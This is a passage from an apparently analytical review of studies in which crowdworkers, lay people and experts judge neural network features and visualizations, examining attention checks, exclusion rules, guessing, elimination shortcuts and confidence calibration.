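After 2021, researchers had a tested procedure for comparing networks or visualization methods online, and a reason to think that they didn't need expert raters. Experts are also hard to find. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) calls the chance of reaching specialists in its own narrow field through a crowdsourcing platform negligible. Some researchers avoid rating their own results on principle. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students without specialized knowledge of the field scored features to reduce bias from the authors.

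The largest of these studies is *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). More than 1,900 MTurk workers did the original two-photograph task for units from nine image networks. The first authors and other members of their laboratory took part only in a pilot, used to set the number of units. In that pilot, accuracy differed by 10 points between InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small manipulations of its input. The researchers had decided that 10 points would be a practically relevant difference. The crowd study then found no practically relevant difference between any of the nine networks. The pilot was not designed to compare experts with workers, and small pilots often exaggerate differences, so these results are weak evidence that the two groups disagree.

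For two networks, the same study also made the task harder by using photographs with less extreme activations. Accuracy with feature visualizations dropped nearly to chance. Experts would have had room to do better than workers on this harder version, but only workers took it.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) also reused the occlusion test, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, to evaluate a new method, MACO. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Olah's method optimizes both, which in large modern networks tends to fill the picture with fine, unreadable patterns. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average for real photographs and optimizes only the phases. An optional mask fades out the parts of the image that the optimization hardly changed.

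Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people on Prolific and analyzed the answers of 174. Each participant saw images from Olah's method, MACO with the mask, or MACO without it, or saw no visualizations. The 57 trials covered three networks and 19 units, all from the output layer, where each unit stands for a class such as "peacock" or "broccoli".

The researchers also had to change where they placed the squares. In a pilot with 42 people, participants without a visualization got 83% right, because one of the two squares often landed on the background and made the answer obvious. In the final version, that square covered a different object or another part of the same object.

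The results are in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 60% accuracy means odds of 1.5. An increase of 0.69 in log-odds doubles the odds. The last column of the table converts the results to accuracy, assuming that people without visualizations scored 60%, as they did in the 2021 experiment.

| Visualizations shown | Log-odds above the group with none | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy if the group with none scored 60% |
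|---|---|---|---|
| Olah's method | 0.26 | 1.3 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO were significantly better than Olah's method and no visualization. The two versions did not differ significantly from each other, and Olah's method did not differ significantly from no visualization. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO, unlike Olah's method, helps people understand deeper networks.

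The second half of that conclusion goes too far. The 0.26 for Olah's method, calculated from the published differences, is about twice its standard error. On its own it would be borderline significant, but it was not significant after a correction for comparing four groups in pairs. It is also close to what Zimmermann and colleagues had found, since a rise from 60% to 67% is a difference of 0.30 in log-odds. So the two crowds gave nearly the same estimate for Olah's method, though one paper reported a small benefit and the other reported none.

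*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) ran a small version of the same test with 42 participants, and its still newer method, also called VITAL, did best. For units inside the network, accuracy was 95% with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Olah's method. For units in the output layer, it was 100%, 93% and 90%. The paper gives participants' ages and gender only for a separate rating study, and does not report what participants knew about neural networks.

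These scores are too high to distinguish the methods well. The output-layer percentages correspond to 42, 39 and 38 right answers out of 42, so MACO beat Olah's method by a single answer. MACO's clear advantage on Prolific did not reappear, but this test was too easy and too small to contradict it. Görgün and colleagues do not describe their participants' expertise, so the two studies may differ in their raters as well as their images.

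### Experts and lay people on a different question

*Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (2024) has the nearest later comparison of experts with lay people, but it concerns whole concepts instead of single units. Its method uses an image generator to produce pictures of things that matter to a network when it recognizes a class, such as stripes for "zebra". Older methods retrieve such concepts by cutting pieces out of photographs of the class. In a survey, 50 people saw a photograph followed by one generated and one retrieved concept, and the researchers recorded which concepts they recognized as important to the network. The two kinds were similarly important by an automatic measure.

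Lay participants recognized the retrieved concepts 93% of the time and the generated ones 8% of the time. For experts, the figures were 90% and 35%. Both groups recognized the retrieved concepts more often, by 85 percentage points among lay participants and 55 among experts. In this interaction, expertise changed the size of the difference but not its direction.

The experts' 26-point lead on generated concepts is unlikely to be due to chance. The table of results lists 260 lay answers and 240 expert ones, or about ten per person. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number from different people. But even if each person's answers counted as only one, the lead would be more than two standard errors.

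The result does not contradict the laboratory finding of Borowski and colleagues, because their participants only had to match images. Participants in the concept survey had to judge what a network is likely to use, which is easier for people who know that image networks often rely on textures and backgrounds. Experts may also be more willing to believe that an odd-looking picture matters.

In a separate part of the study, 19 machine-learning engineers chose the concepts they thought were relevant to recognizing a zebra. The network used every concept they were shown, but they weren't told this. All of them chose the stripes, some chose the mud, and most missed a concept whose pictures showed trees.

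## Do attention checks and exclusions change the conclusions?

Borowski and colleagues kept everyone's answers in both their laboratory experiments. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 323 MTurk workers on the occlusion task and kept 250, excluding nearly a quarter. A comparison of the laboratory and MTurk results therefore depends partly on whom the researchers excluded.

Careless answers that pass the attention checks make every method look less helpful than it is, but they reverse the ranking of two methods only in special circumstances. The exclusions probably raised the workers' average by less than 4 points. That is too little to explain their low scores, but it is large compared with the gap of 1 to 6 points between the workers and the two authors.

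### What each check catches

A catch trial has an obvious answer. In the laboratory, one of the two query photographs was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so the share of inattentive answers is about twice the share of misses, or roughly 2% in the first experiment and 4% in the second.

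The 13 missed catch trials came from nine people, and nobody missed more than two. Borowski and colleagues had planned to use the catch trials to decide whether to drop blocks of trials, for example when a participant got tired. Because there were so few misses, they expected that exclusions wouldn't change the results, so they dropped nothing.

The first experiment also repeated some trials at the end. With both kinds of reference image, participants mostly gave the same answer again, which people who click at random would do only half the time. This is weaker evidence of attention, since many participants said they remembered the trials.

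Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the exclusion rules for their online experiments before collecting data. Colin and colleagues also set rules in advance for their study on Prolific. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| | Laboratory | MTurk replication | MTurk occlusion test | Prolific study (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch trials per person | 18 or 32 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Catch trials needed to pass | no minimum | 2 | 2 | 4 |
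| Practice trials needed to pass | no minimum | no minimum | all 4 in a block, within 5 attempts | 4 of 6 |
| Time spent on instructions | no minimum | at least 15 s | at least 20 s | no rule reported |
| Total time | no limit | 90 to 600 s | 90 to 900 s | within 3 standard deviations of the mean |
| Choosing the same side every time | no rule | not allowed | not allowed | does not apply |
| People excluded | none | a minority | 73 of 323 | about 60 of 440 |

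In the occlusion test, the rules were looser for workers who saw no reference images. They had no practice threshold, and the minimum times were 15 seconds for the instructions and 40 seconds overall.

A worker who clicks at random has a fair chance of passing some of the MTurk rules. Random clicking on three catch trials produces eight equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and four of them include the two or more right answers needed to pass. The catch trials therefore remove only half of the random clickers.

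The practice test removes more random clickers than the catch trials do. A random clicker has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four trials in a practice block right, and a 28% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. About 14% of random clickers would pass both the practice test and the catch trials. The replication had no practice threshold, so about half of its random clickers would have stayed in the data if they had taken long enough.

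The other rules catch only extreme behavior. A worker who chose the left image 20 times and the right image once would satisfy the rule about sides. A worker who read for 20 seconds could complete at least 25 trials in the next 70 seconds and still meet the 90-second minimum. That is at most 2.8 seconds per trial, while workers in the final sample typically took 4 to 9 seconds. The upper time limit may remove someone who took a break or studied the images unusually carefully.

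The exclusion rules overlap, since someone who rushes may well miss the catch trials too. The failures that Zimmermann and colleagues plot for each rule add up to more than the number of workers they excluded. They paid the excluded workers anyway and offered the same task to someone else, so each condition had exactly 50 people.

An attentive worker can still fail a catch trial. In the occlusion test, the catch trials were real trials that the two first authors picked as the easiest, and a worker who saw something else in the reference images could get one wrong. Such a mistake is less likely when one of the query images is an exact copy of a reference image.

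### How guessing dilutes a result

Suppose that attentive answers are right with probability *p*, and that a share *c* of all answers are guesses, which are right half the time. The accuracy that researchers observe is then

observed accuracy = (1 − *c*)*p* + 0.5*c* = 0.5 + (1 − *c*)(*p* − 0.5)

The second form shows that guessing pulls every score toward 50% by the same proportion. If the share of guesses is the same for two methods, A and B, the gap between them becomes

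observed gap = (1 − *c*)(*p*ᴬ − *p*ᴮ)

If a fraction *c* of participants guess, the gap between two methods is multiplied by 1 − *c*, so the better method stays ahead unless everyone guesses. With 10% guessing, a 20-point gap shrinks to 18 points. Smaller gaps are harder to detect, so a study needs about 1/(1 − *c*)² times as many answers. With 20% guessing, it needs about 56% more.

In the MTurk replication, workers scored 84% with exemplars and 65% with feature visualizations. Whether guessing can explain these scores depends on which laboratory scores they are compared with. The mixed group in the second laboratory experiment saw the same kind of display and scored 91% and 72%. If 17% of that group's answers had been guesses, its scores would have been 84% and 68%. The 68% is only 3 points above the workers' 65%, which itself has a margin of error of 3 points.

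The ten experts in the first experiment scored 92% and 82%. Lowering their 92% to 84% would require replacing 19% of their answers with random guesses. That would lower their 82% only to 76%, still 11 points above the workers' score.

Neither starting point is ideal. The first experiment included all nine of the replication's units but no lay people. The second included lay people, who are more like the workers, but only five of its 80 units were in the replication. Equal guessing also cannot explain why the gap for the nine units was wider on MTurk than in the laboratory.

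The good fit with the second experiment therefore shows only that a modest amount of guessing could explain the workers' lower scores, if the units were about equally hard and attentive workers were about as good as the mixed group. It doesn't show that 17% of the answers were guesses, because that figure was chosen to match the exemplar score, which leaves only one score to test the prediction against.

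Another possibility is that the workers paid attention but found the task harder than the experts did. Suppose this lowered their odds of a correct answer by the same factor for both kinds of image. With exemplars, the experts' odds were 92 to 8, or 11.5, and the workers' were 84 to 16, or 5.25, which is lower by a factor of 2.2. The workers' odds with feature visualizations would then be the experts' odds (82 to 18, or 4.6) divided by 2.2, which is 2.1, or an accuracy of 68%.

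So the experts' scores plus a harder task predict 84% and 68%, the same as the mixed group's scores plus 17% guessing, and we can't use the workers' two averages to choose between these explanations. Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison with the laboratory data also suggests that difficulty played a part, because the difference between exemplars and visualizations was 2.1 times as large on MTurk as in the laboratory when measured in accuracy, but only 1.35 times as large in odds. Scores close to 100% leave little room for a gap in accuracy, and a harder test can widen it.

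A high score limits how many answers could have been guesses. If a share *c* of the answers were guesses, *c*/2 of the answers would be wrong even if attentive workers never made a mistake. The workers got 16% wrong with exemplars, so at most 32% of those answers were guesses.

The same reasoning helps with the later MTurk study of nine image networks, which found no practically relevant difference between them. Colin and colleagues cite its scores of 83% and 80% for two of the networks, so at most 40% of the answers for either were guesses. If the share was the same for both, a true 10-point difference would still have appeared as at least 6 points. Widespread carelessness is therefore not a good explanation for the similar scores of these two networks. The limit is of little use for the occlusion test, where a score of 67% allows up to 66% guessing.

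### When carelessness can reverse a ranking

The better method is only certain to score higher if raters guess equally often with both. Suppose attentive raters get 75% right with method A and 70% with method B, and guesses are right half the time. If raters guess on 30% of answers for A but only 5% for B, the observed scores are 67.5% and 69%, so the worse method scores higher.

Guessing is especially likely to differ between methods when each person sees only one, as in both MTurk experiments. A few laboratory participants said that the synthetic images were exhausting, and an unsupervised worker who tires of them can start clicking at random. In the laboratory, everyone judged both methods, so a generally careless person would lower both scores. Fatigue can still affect one method more than the other, but Borowski and colleagues varied the order of the two kinds of image to balance this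 out.

Unequal guessing is unlikely to explain why exemplars won on MTurk. If feature visualizations were equally helpful, the workers who saw them would have had to guess on an extra 56% of trials to lower their score from 84% to 65%. Both groups had the same pay and exclusion rules, and exemplars also won in the laboratory, where participants missed hardly any catch trials. But unequal guessing could hide a small advantage. If one method truly scores 70% and another 67%, guessing on 15% of trials with the better method alone would erase the difference.

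Careless answers can also follow a pattern, such as always choosing the same side. In these experiments, that does no more harm than random guessing, because the researchers randomized the position of the correct image. They also made workers click a central "Continue" button after each trial so that the cursor didn't start closer to one of the images.

Rules of thumb are more of a problem. In the occlusion test, the plain-area rule alone gets 63% right. Attention checks may well miss a worker who follows it, because he or she does look at the pictures. If *g* is the accuracy of the shortcut and *c* is now the share of answers that rely on it, the observed gap becomes

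observed gap = (1 − *c*)(*p*ᴬ − *p*ᴮ) + *c*(*g*ᴬ − *g*ᴮ)

The last term disappears if the shortcut works equally well for both methods, as it did in the occlusion test, where every condition used the same sets of photographs. A study that compares networks usually needs different photographs for each network, and the shortcut may work better on some than on others. Suppose attentive workers get 72% right for network A and 69% for network B, while workers using the shortcut get 50% and 63%. If workers use the shortcut on 30% of trials, the observed scores are 65% for A and 67% for B, which reverses the ranking.

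Ratings are even more vulnerable to careless answers, because there is no score that would show who is guessing. Kay (2025) points out that people are bad at answering randomly. Many careless respondents pick the same option repeatedly, which survey researchers call straightlining, and others cycle through a few options to avoid detection.

If a fixed share of raters give every feature 4 out of 5, the measured difference between two methods shrinks but doesn't reverse. These raters also look reliable, because any two of them agree on every feature without having looked at any. A researcher who relies on raw agreement may therefore conclude that the features have clear meanings.

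### The cost of removing people

Requiring a minimum practice score removes people who are trying but aren't good at the task, as well as those who aren't trying, so it can hide any advantage experts have. How much it raises the crowdworkers' average depends on how many attempts people get.

In an invented example, everyone pays attention. Half of the recruits get 95% of the easy practice trials and 75% of the main trials right, while the other half get 70% and 60%. Without a practice threshold, average accuracy on the main trials is 67.5%. The table shows what happens if recruits must get all four practice trials in a block right.

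| Attempts allowed | More able half who pass | Less able half who pass | Average on the main trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Five | almost 100% | 75% | 68.6% |
| One | 81% | 24% | 71.6% |

The threshold raises the average by only about a point when workers have five attempts, as in the occlusion test. In practice the effect may be smaller, because workers received feedback on the practice trials and the same ten trials could come up again in a later attempt. With a single attempt, the threshold would raise the average by 4 points, more than the difference between some explanation methods.

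The number of exclusions also limits how much the rules together could have raised the scores. The 250 workers Zimmermann and colleagues kept averaged about 65% or 66% across the five conditions. If the other 73 had averaged 50%, the score expected from random clicking, the average for all 323 would have been about 62%. The rules therefore raised the average by less than 4 points, and by even less if some of the 73 were attentive.

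Without any exclusions, the two authors' lead over the workers might have been as large as 5 to 10 points instead of 1 to 6. So the finding that workers came close to the authors applies to workers who passed the checks. That is the right comparison for a researcher who plans to use the same checks, but it is weaker evidence about people in general.

Exclusion rules can also distort a comparison between methods if they are stricter in one condition than in another. In the occlusion test, workers who saw no reference images didn't have to pass the practice test, because there was no obvious right answer without them. These workers also earned $0.70 for a shorter session, or about $12 an hour for those in the final sample, while the other workers earned about $18 an hour.

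Some of the 7-point benefit attributed to reference images could therefore come from stricter selection and better pay. That part is probably small, because a threshold with five attempts changes the average very little. The two authors, who faced no exclusion rules, were also less accurate without reference images.

### Does it matter where the workers come from?

Early studies of MTurk were encouraging. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* describes research in which personality scales were almost exactly as reliable on MTurk as in person, even when workers earned as little as one cent. The Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data* discusses a study in which attention checks made no difference for workers with good reputations, those who had at least 95% of their past work approved. Only 66% of workers with lower reputations passed the checks. The article recommends using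 only high-reputation workers and leaving out the checks.

The advice to recruit only MTurk workers with an approval rate of at least 95% is out of date. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, mention a "bot crisis" on MTurk in 2018 and report that this threshold no longer works. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (July 2025) compared workers recruited without restrictions, workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, and "master" workers, who hold a special MTurk qualification. The questionnaires contained each question twice in slightly different words, along with attention checks of increasing difficulty.

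The unrestricted workers and those with 95% approval both missed many checks, answered inconsistently and tended to give the same answer to every question in a series. The study recommends master workers, especially when a researcher doesn't need a large sample or people who are new to such studies. Feature studies often need both a large sample, to compare many networks, and newcomers, because people who have done similar tests might have learned shortcuts.

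Kay's *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk* compared MTurk with two other platforms, Prolific and Connect. Kay gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other, so the answers should be negatively correlated. Most pairs were negatively correlated among 100 people on Prolific and 100 on Connect, but more than 96% were positively correlated in two MTurk samples of 400 and 600 people.

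Random answers would have produced correlations near zero. Positive correlations appear when many people give similar answers to both statements, as straightliners do. Common attention checks did not solve the problem. For feature studies, this is a concern mainly with ratings, because an answer of 4 looks the same whether or not the rater looked at the feature.

In a forced-choice task, a bad sample lowers scores. If 60% of answers were guesses, the laboratory's 91% and 72% would fall to 66% and 59%, and the gap would shrink from 19 points to 8. A researcher who compared two fairly similar methods with such a sample would probably find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the methods are equally good.

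Screening within MTurk can help. CloudResearch, a company that recruits participants through MTurk, had assessed about 165,000 workers and blocked about 65,000 of them. Hauser and colleagues compared approved, blocked and ordinary workers, 900 people in all. The approved workers identified the content of images more accurately, understood texts better and passed more attention checks. The image result is especially relevant to feature studies. Several of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which has an interest in the outcome, but they registered their study plan in advance.

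*From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research* also suggests that who takes a test matters more than where they take it. It gave a memory task to students in a laboratory, students online, and workers on MTurk and Prolific. Even in the laboratory, only 87.6% of the students' data met all the quality criteria. Strict enough rules will thus exclude some people from any group, and a fair comparison between experts and a crowd would apply the same rules to both.

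High exclusion rates don't always mean that workers are careless. In *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) reexamine an MTurk survey with 529 respondents. Of these, 193 were ineligible, 136 failed a quiz about the consent form, and 60 didn't complete the survey. The survey therefore lost 74% of its respondents, but about half of those losses were due to eligibility, which has nothing to do with attention. Cuskley and Sulik argue that researchers should design their studies and recruitment around such problems instead of blaming the platform.

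Zimmermann and colleagues did much of this in 2021. They aimed to pay about $15 an hour, explained the task at length with a worked example, admitted only workers from six English-speaking countries, and first checked that they could reproduce a known laboratory result on MTurk. Because MTurk samples can vary so much, a researcher who uses the platform today would need to repeat that check instead of relying on the 2021 replication.

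### Raters who ask a language model

Attention checks are meant to catch people, or simple programs, that answer without looking at the images. A participant who hands the task to an AI model can still pass the catch trials, because the model can recognize that a query image is a copy of a reference image. The participant can meet a minimum time requirement by waiting.

This was hardly a concern for the 2021 experiments, since the public had no chatbots that could interpret images well, but it is for any study that recruits people online now. The shortcut formula shows what could happen if *c* is the share of answers that come from a model and *g* is the model's accuracy. If the model is better at the task than people are, it raises the crowd's score, and the crowd may seem to match the experts. If the model is most accurate with a different method than people are, enough of its answers can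 reverse the ranking. Stricter attention checks could make both problems worse, because they remove careless people and keep the model's answers.

Written answers are probably the most vulnerable to chatbot use, since a participant can paste in a chatbot's response. In one of their two tests, Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features in their own words, and treated similar descriptions of a feature as a sign that its meaning was clear. Participants who used the same chatbot could submit similar descriptions even if people would disagree about the feature. The study's three exclusion rules, based on practice trials, catch trials and total time, would not reliably detect chatbot use.

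A laboratory session avoids the problem because a researcher can make sure participants use only the images on the screen. Even a small supervised group could help check a large online one if both answered the same trials. If the online crowd did much better than the supervised group, or its descriptions were much more alike, that would be a reason for suspicion.

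## Can raters be attentive, confident and still wrong?

Attention checks remove raters who don't look at the images, but raters who pass every check can still misunderstand the unit. They sometimes pick the right photograph for the wrong reason, feel sure of a poor answer, or find a pattern in the examples that poorly predicts what the unit responds to. People with technical training are prone to overconfidence too, although most of the evidence for that comes from studies of other kinds of explanation.

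### Ruling out the wrong photograph

In their 2023 study of nine image networks, Zimmermann and colleagues gave MTurk workers the original two-photograph task, with weakly and strongly activating reference images. They tested 84 randomly chosen units from each network. Each worker judged 40 units and got feedback after every trial. With exemplars, the workers were right about 80% of the time for every network.

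The task lets participants answer by elimination, a shortcut that Colin and colleagues criticize. In one of their examples, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, so participants can infer that a query photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer, even if they can't say what the unit does detect.

Colin and colleagues measured this shortcut using trials for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each unit's range (ranked 25,000th out of 50,000), which revealed almost nothing about what activates the unit.

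If people had to understand the unit to answer correctly, they would now have scored 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 people got 60.0% of 2,480 trials right (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 people got 53.6% of 1,840 trials right (51.3% to 55.9%).

Researchers usually want to claim that people can see what a unit detects, and a score that includes elimination overstates that. Elimination could also distort comparisons of raters. If experts are quicker to notice this shortcut, they will score higher than lay people without understanding the units any better. Elimination is still arguably a legitimate strategy, since the test is about prediction and someone who knows what a unit does not respond to can predict part of its behavior.

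### Is it right to subtract the baseline?

Colin and colleagues compare each network's original score with its own baseline. ResNet-50's score of 83% is 23 points above its baseline, and ViT-B/32's score of 80% is about 26 points above its own (they give 27), so the order of the two networks reverses.

However, subtracting each network's baseline would rank ViT-B/32 above ResNet-50 even if people understood every unit in both perfectly. They would score 100% on both networks, which is 46 points above the baseline for ViT-B/32 and 40 points above it for ResNet-50.

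Whether subtraction is fair depends on how often elimination and understanding solve the same trials. Suppose people guess whenever neither works. A baseline of 60% then means elimination solves 20% of the ResNet-50 trials, because guessing on the other 80% adds 40 points. For ViT-B/32, elimination solves about 7%. The table shows the share of trials people must have been able to solve by understanding the strongly activating images, under three assumptions about the overlap.

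| Overlap between elimination and understanding | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| None: they never solve the same trial (plain subtraction) | 46% | 53% |
| Chance: they are independent of each other | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Complete: understanding solves every trial that elimination solves (raw scores) | 66% | 60% |

There is very likely some overlap, since a unit with a very clear pattern should often be easy both ways. The two networks are practically tied if the overlap is about what chance would produce, but ResNet-50 is ahead again if it is much larger.

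The original order was also uncertain. In the pilot for the 2023 study, accuracy varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 84 units per network, that variation alone gives the difference between two networks a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. The reversed gap of 3.4 points has a standard error of about 1.9 points even if we count only chance variation in individual answers, so it is uncertain too. Both gaps are well below the 10 points that Zimmermann and colleagues considered practically relevant.

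The control experiment is good evidence that elimination inflates forced-choice scores, and inflates them more for some networks than for others, so differences of a few points between networks are unreliable. But the experiment does not show that people understand ViT-B/32 better than ResNet-50.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that gave raters no second photograph to rule out. They used these tasks to compare six vision transformers, networks that divide an image into square patches and process them together. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labeled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which researchers train on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

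The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer of each model, which gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others. They then showed all six models the same 559 photographs and, for each photograph, picked the three features that contributed most to the model's classification. Choosing features at random might have favored some models by luck.

Colin and colleagues recruited native English speakers on Prolific and analyzed about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed all the quality checks. Participants saw a feature visualization made with MACO, nine exemplars, and a heatmap for each exemplar showing where the feature was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

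The score for a click depends on how active the feature is at that spot compared with the rest of the photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels that are no more active than the clicked one, and let *m* be the share that are no more active than the photograph's average. Then

score = 0.5 × *p*/*m*, if *p* is less than *m*

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*), otherwise

Suppose a feature is active in only a small area, so that 70% of the pixels are below average and *m* is 0.7. A click on a pixel more active than 85% of the pixels in the photograph scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75.

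Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5*m*, which is 0.40 in this example. A random click therefore scores lower on average on a concentrated feature than on a diffuse one. This can't explain why the foundation models did worse, because their features tend to be more diffuse, which gives them a slight advantage.

A bigger problem is that people may click on the main object in a photograph whatever the reference images show, which would often score better than clicking at random. Repeating the task with uninformative reference images would test this, but the paper reports that control only for the forced-choice task. It is therefore unclear how much of a high score on the clicking task reflects understanding.

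Descriptions get two scores, one for plausibility and one for agreement. For plausibility, a program cuts a small square from each exemplar around the point where the feature is most active. CLIP turns the squares and the description into vectors, and the score is the average similarity between the description and the squares. Descriptions of unrelated features average 0.19, and scores in practice range from 0.13 to 0.35. For agreement, a language model turns different people's descriptions of the same feature into vectors, and the score is their average similarity to one another.

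| Model | Learned from | Clicks (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labeled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labeled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
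| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B did significantly better than all four foundation models of about the same size, both on clicks and on descriptions. The models ranked similarly on both tasks. Those whose features were active in small, well-defined areas did best, perhaps because such areas give people something definite to look at.

The click scores depend on the heatmaps, which only estimate where a feature is active. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps made with a different method, every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points, but ViT-B still came first.

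The plausibility score can miss raters' mistakes because it compares a description with the exemplars, not with the feature's activations on new images. If all nine exemplars show turtles in mud, "turtle" will probably score well even if the feature responds to the mud. A rater could make this mistake confidently, and other participants might well agree.

### How well does confidence track accuracy?

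DINOv2 inspired the most confidence of the six models, but it came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. They add that researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations, so its good reputation among specialists may rest on the same impression the Prolific participants had.

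The differences in confidence are small, though. DINOv2 is only 0.07 points ahead of ViT-B. With about 750 descriptions per model, the difference between two models has a standard error of at least 0.05 if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, so we can't be sure that DINOv2 inspired more confidence than ViT-B. It did clearly inspire more than SigLIP, which had similar click and agreement scores.

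The mismatch between models also depends almost entirely on DINOv2. Ranking the other five by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by clicks, except that CLIP and ViT-S change places. DINOv2's plausibility rank also depends on which model does the scoring. Colin and colleagues tried six alternatives to their usual scorer, and DINOv2 ranked from third to fifth. Its descriptions still scored well above the chance level of 0.19, so participants were confident about descriptions that were somewhat worse than average but not nonsensical.

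The forced-choice data from Zimmermann and colleagues allow a more direct check, because every answer is either right or wrong. With exemplars, confident answers were right more often than unsure ones for almost all of the nine networks. With feature visualizations, this was true for at most two of seven networks. Workers shown visualizations usually couldn't tell which of their answers were right, even though they had passed the quality checks and were getting feedback after every trial.

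Low accuracy with feature visualizations doesn't explain this result. If people knew the answer on 30% of trials and guessed on the rest, they would be 65% accurate. If they could also tell when they were guessing, they would be right on 100% of their confident answers and 50% of the others. Elimination might partly explain the result, since it can lead participants to a correct answer even when the strongly activating images make no sense to them.

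Workers were on average more confident with exemplars than with feature visualizations for every network tested with both, so confidence ratings alone would have correctly identified exemplars as the better method. But the same ratings would not have reliably identified which feature visualizations people had understood. In the MTurk replication, workers also seemed more confident with feature visualizations than people in the laboratory did, even though they were less accurate.

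### Are experts better judges of their own understanding?

The published laboratory results don't separate experts' confidence from lay people's, but Borowski and colleagues made their data public, so readers can check whether experts' confident answers were more reliable than lay people's.

Such an analysis would detect only a fairly large difference between experts and lay people. Suppose each person is very confident on half of the 160 trials, and is right on 90% of those and 70% of the others. Luck alone would make this 20-point difference vary by about 6 points from person to person. With ten experts and thirteen lay people, the average difference in one group would have to be about 8 points larger than in the other for the analysis to detect the gap 80% of the time.

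Direct comparisons of people with and without AI training come from research on other kinds of explanation. A case study in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) suggested that technical background affects how understandable explanations seem and how much confidence they inspire. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 96 undergraduates taking an AI course and 83 MTurk workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming.

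The participants watched three simulated robots cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. All three made the same moves and differed only in their commentary. One robot gave reasons for its moves, one just announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers without labels. The numbers were the algorithm's estimates of how good each possible move was, but the researchers didn't tell participants that.

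The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet they ranked it as more intelligent. Many assumed that numbers implied a sound method, or thought they could use them to find faults, even though they didn't know what the numbers meant. Some MTurk workers also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

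The students ranked the robot with the numbers higher than the workers did on understandability, confidence in its ability and willingness to give it a second chance. The two groups did not differ significantly in how intelligent they thought this robot was (*p* = .18). Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers and that the students were more prone to it.

The written comments support that conclusion better than the rankings do. Participants had to rank the robots without ties, so even someone who realized that all three were equally capable had to put one first. The researchers also recruited the groups from different places, which may have affected their answers as much as the AI course did.

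Professional training doesn't prevent misplaced trust either. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people had high incomes, along with one of two popular tools that chart how each input affects the prediction. The researchers had planted several problems in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 noticed this. One noticed that three differently worded job categories all meant federal employees, though ten recognized that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today.

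The same study included a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe the tools' charts, even after standard tutorials. They tended to favor deploying a model despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less, which suggests that practical experience helps. The study had no lay group, so we can't tell whether the data scientists did better or worse than untrained people would have. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused and overtrusted such tools.

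Only part of this evidence applies to features. The students and data scientists judged whole systems, and the data scientists had to read technical charts. Feature raters usually look at photographs or short passages, which anyone can understand, and try to identify what they have in common. The two studies are therefore weak evidence about how accurate experts would be in a forced-choice task.

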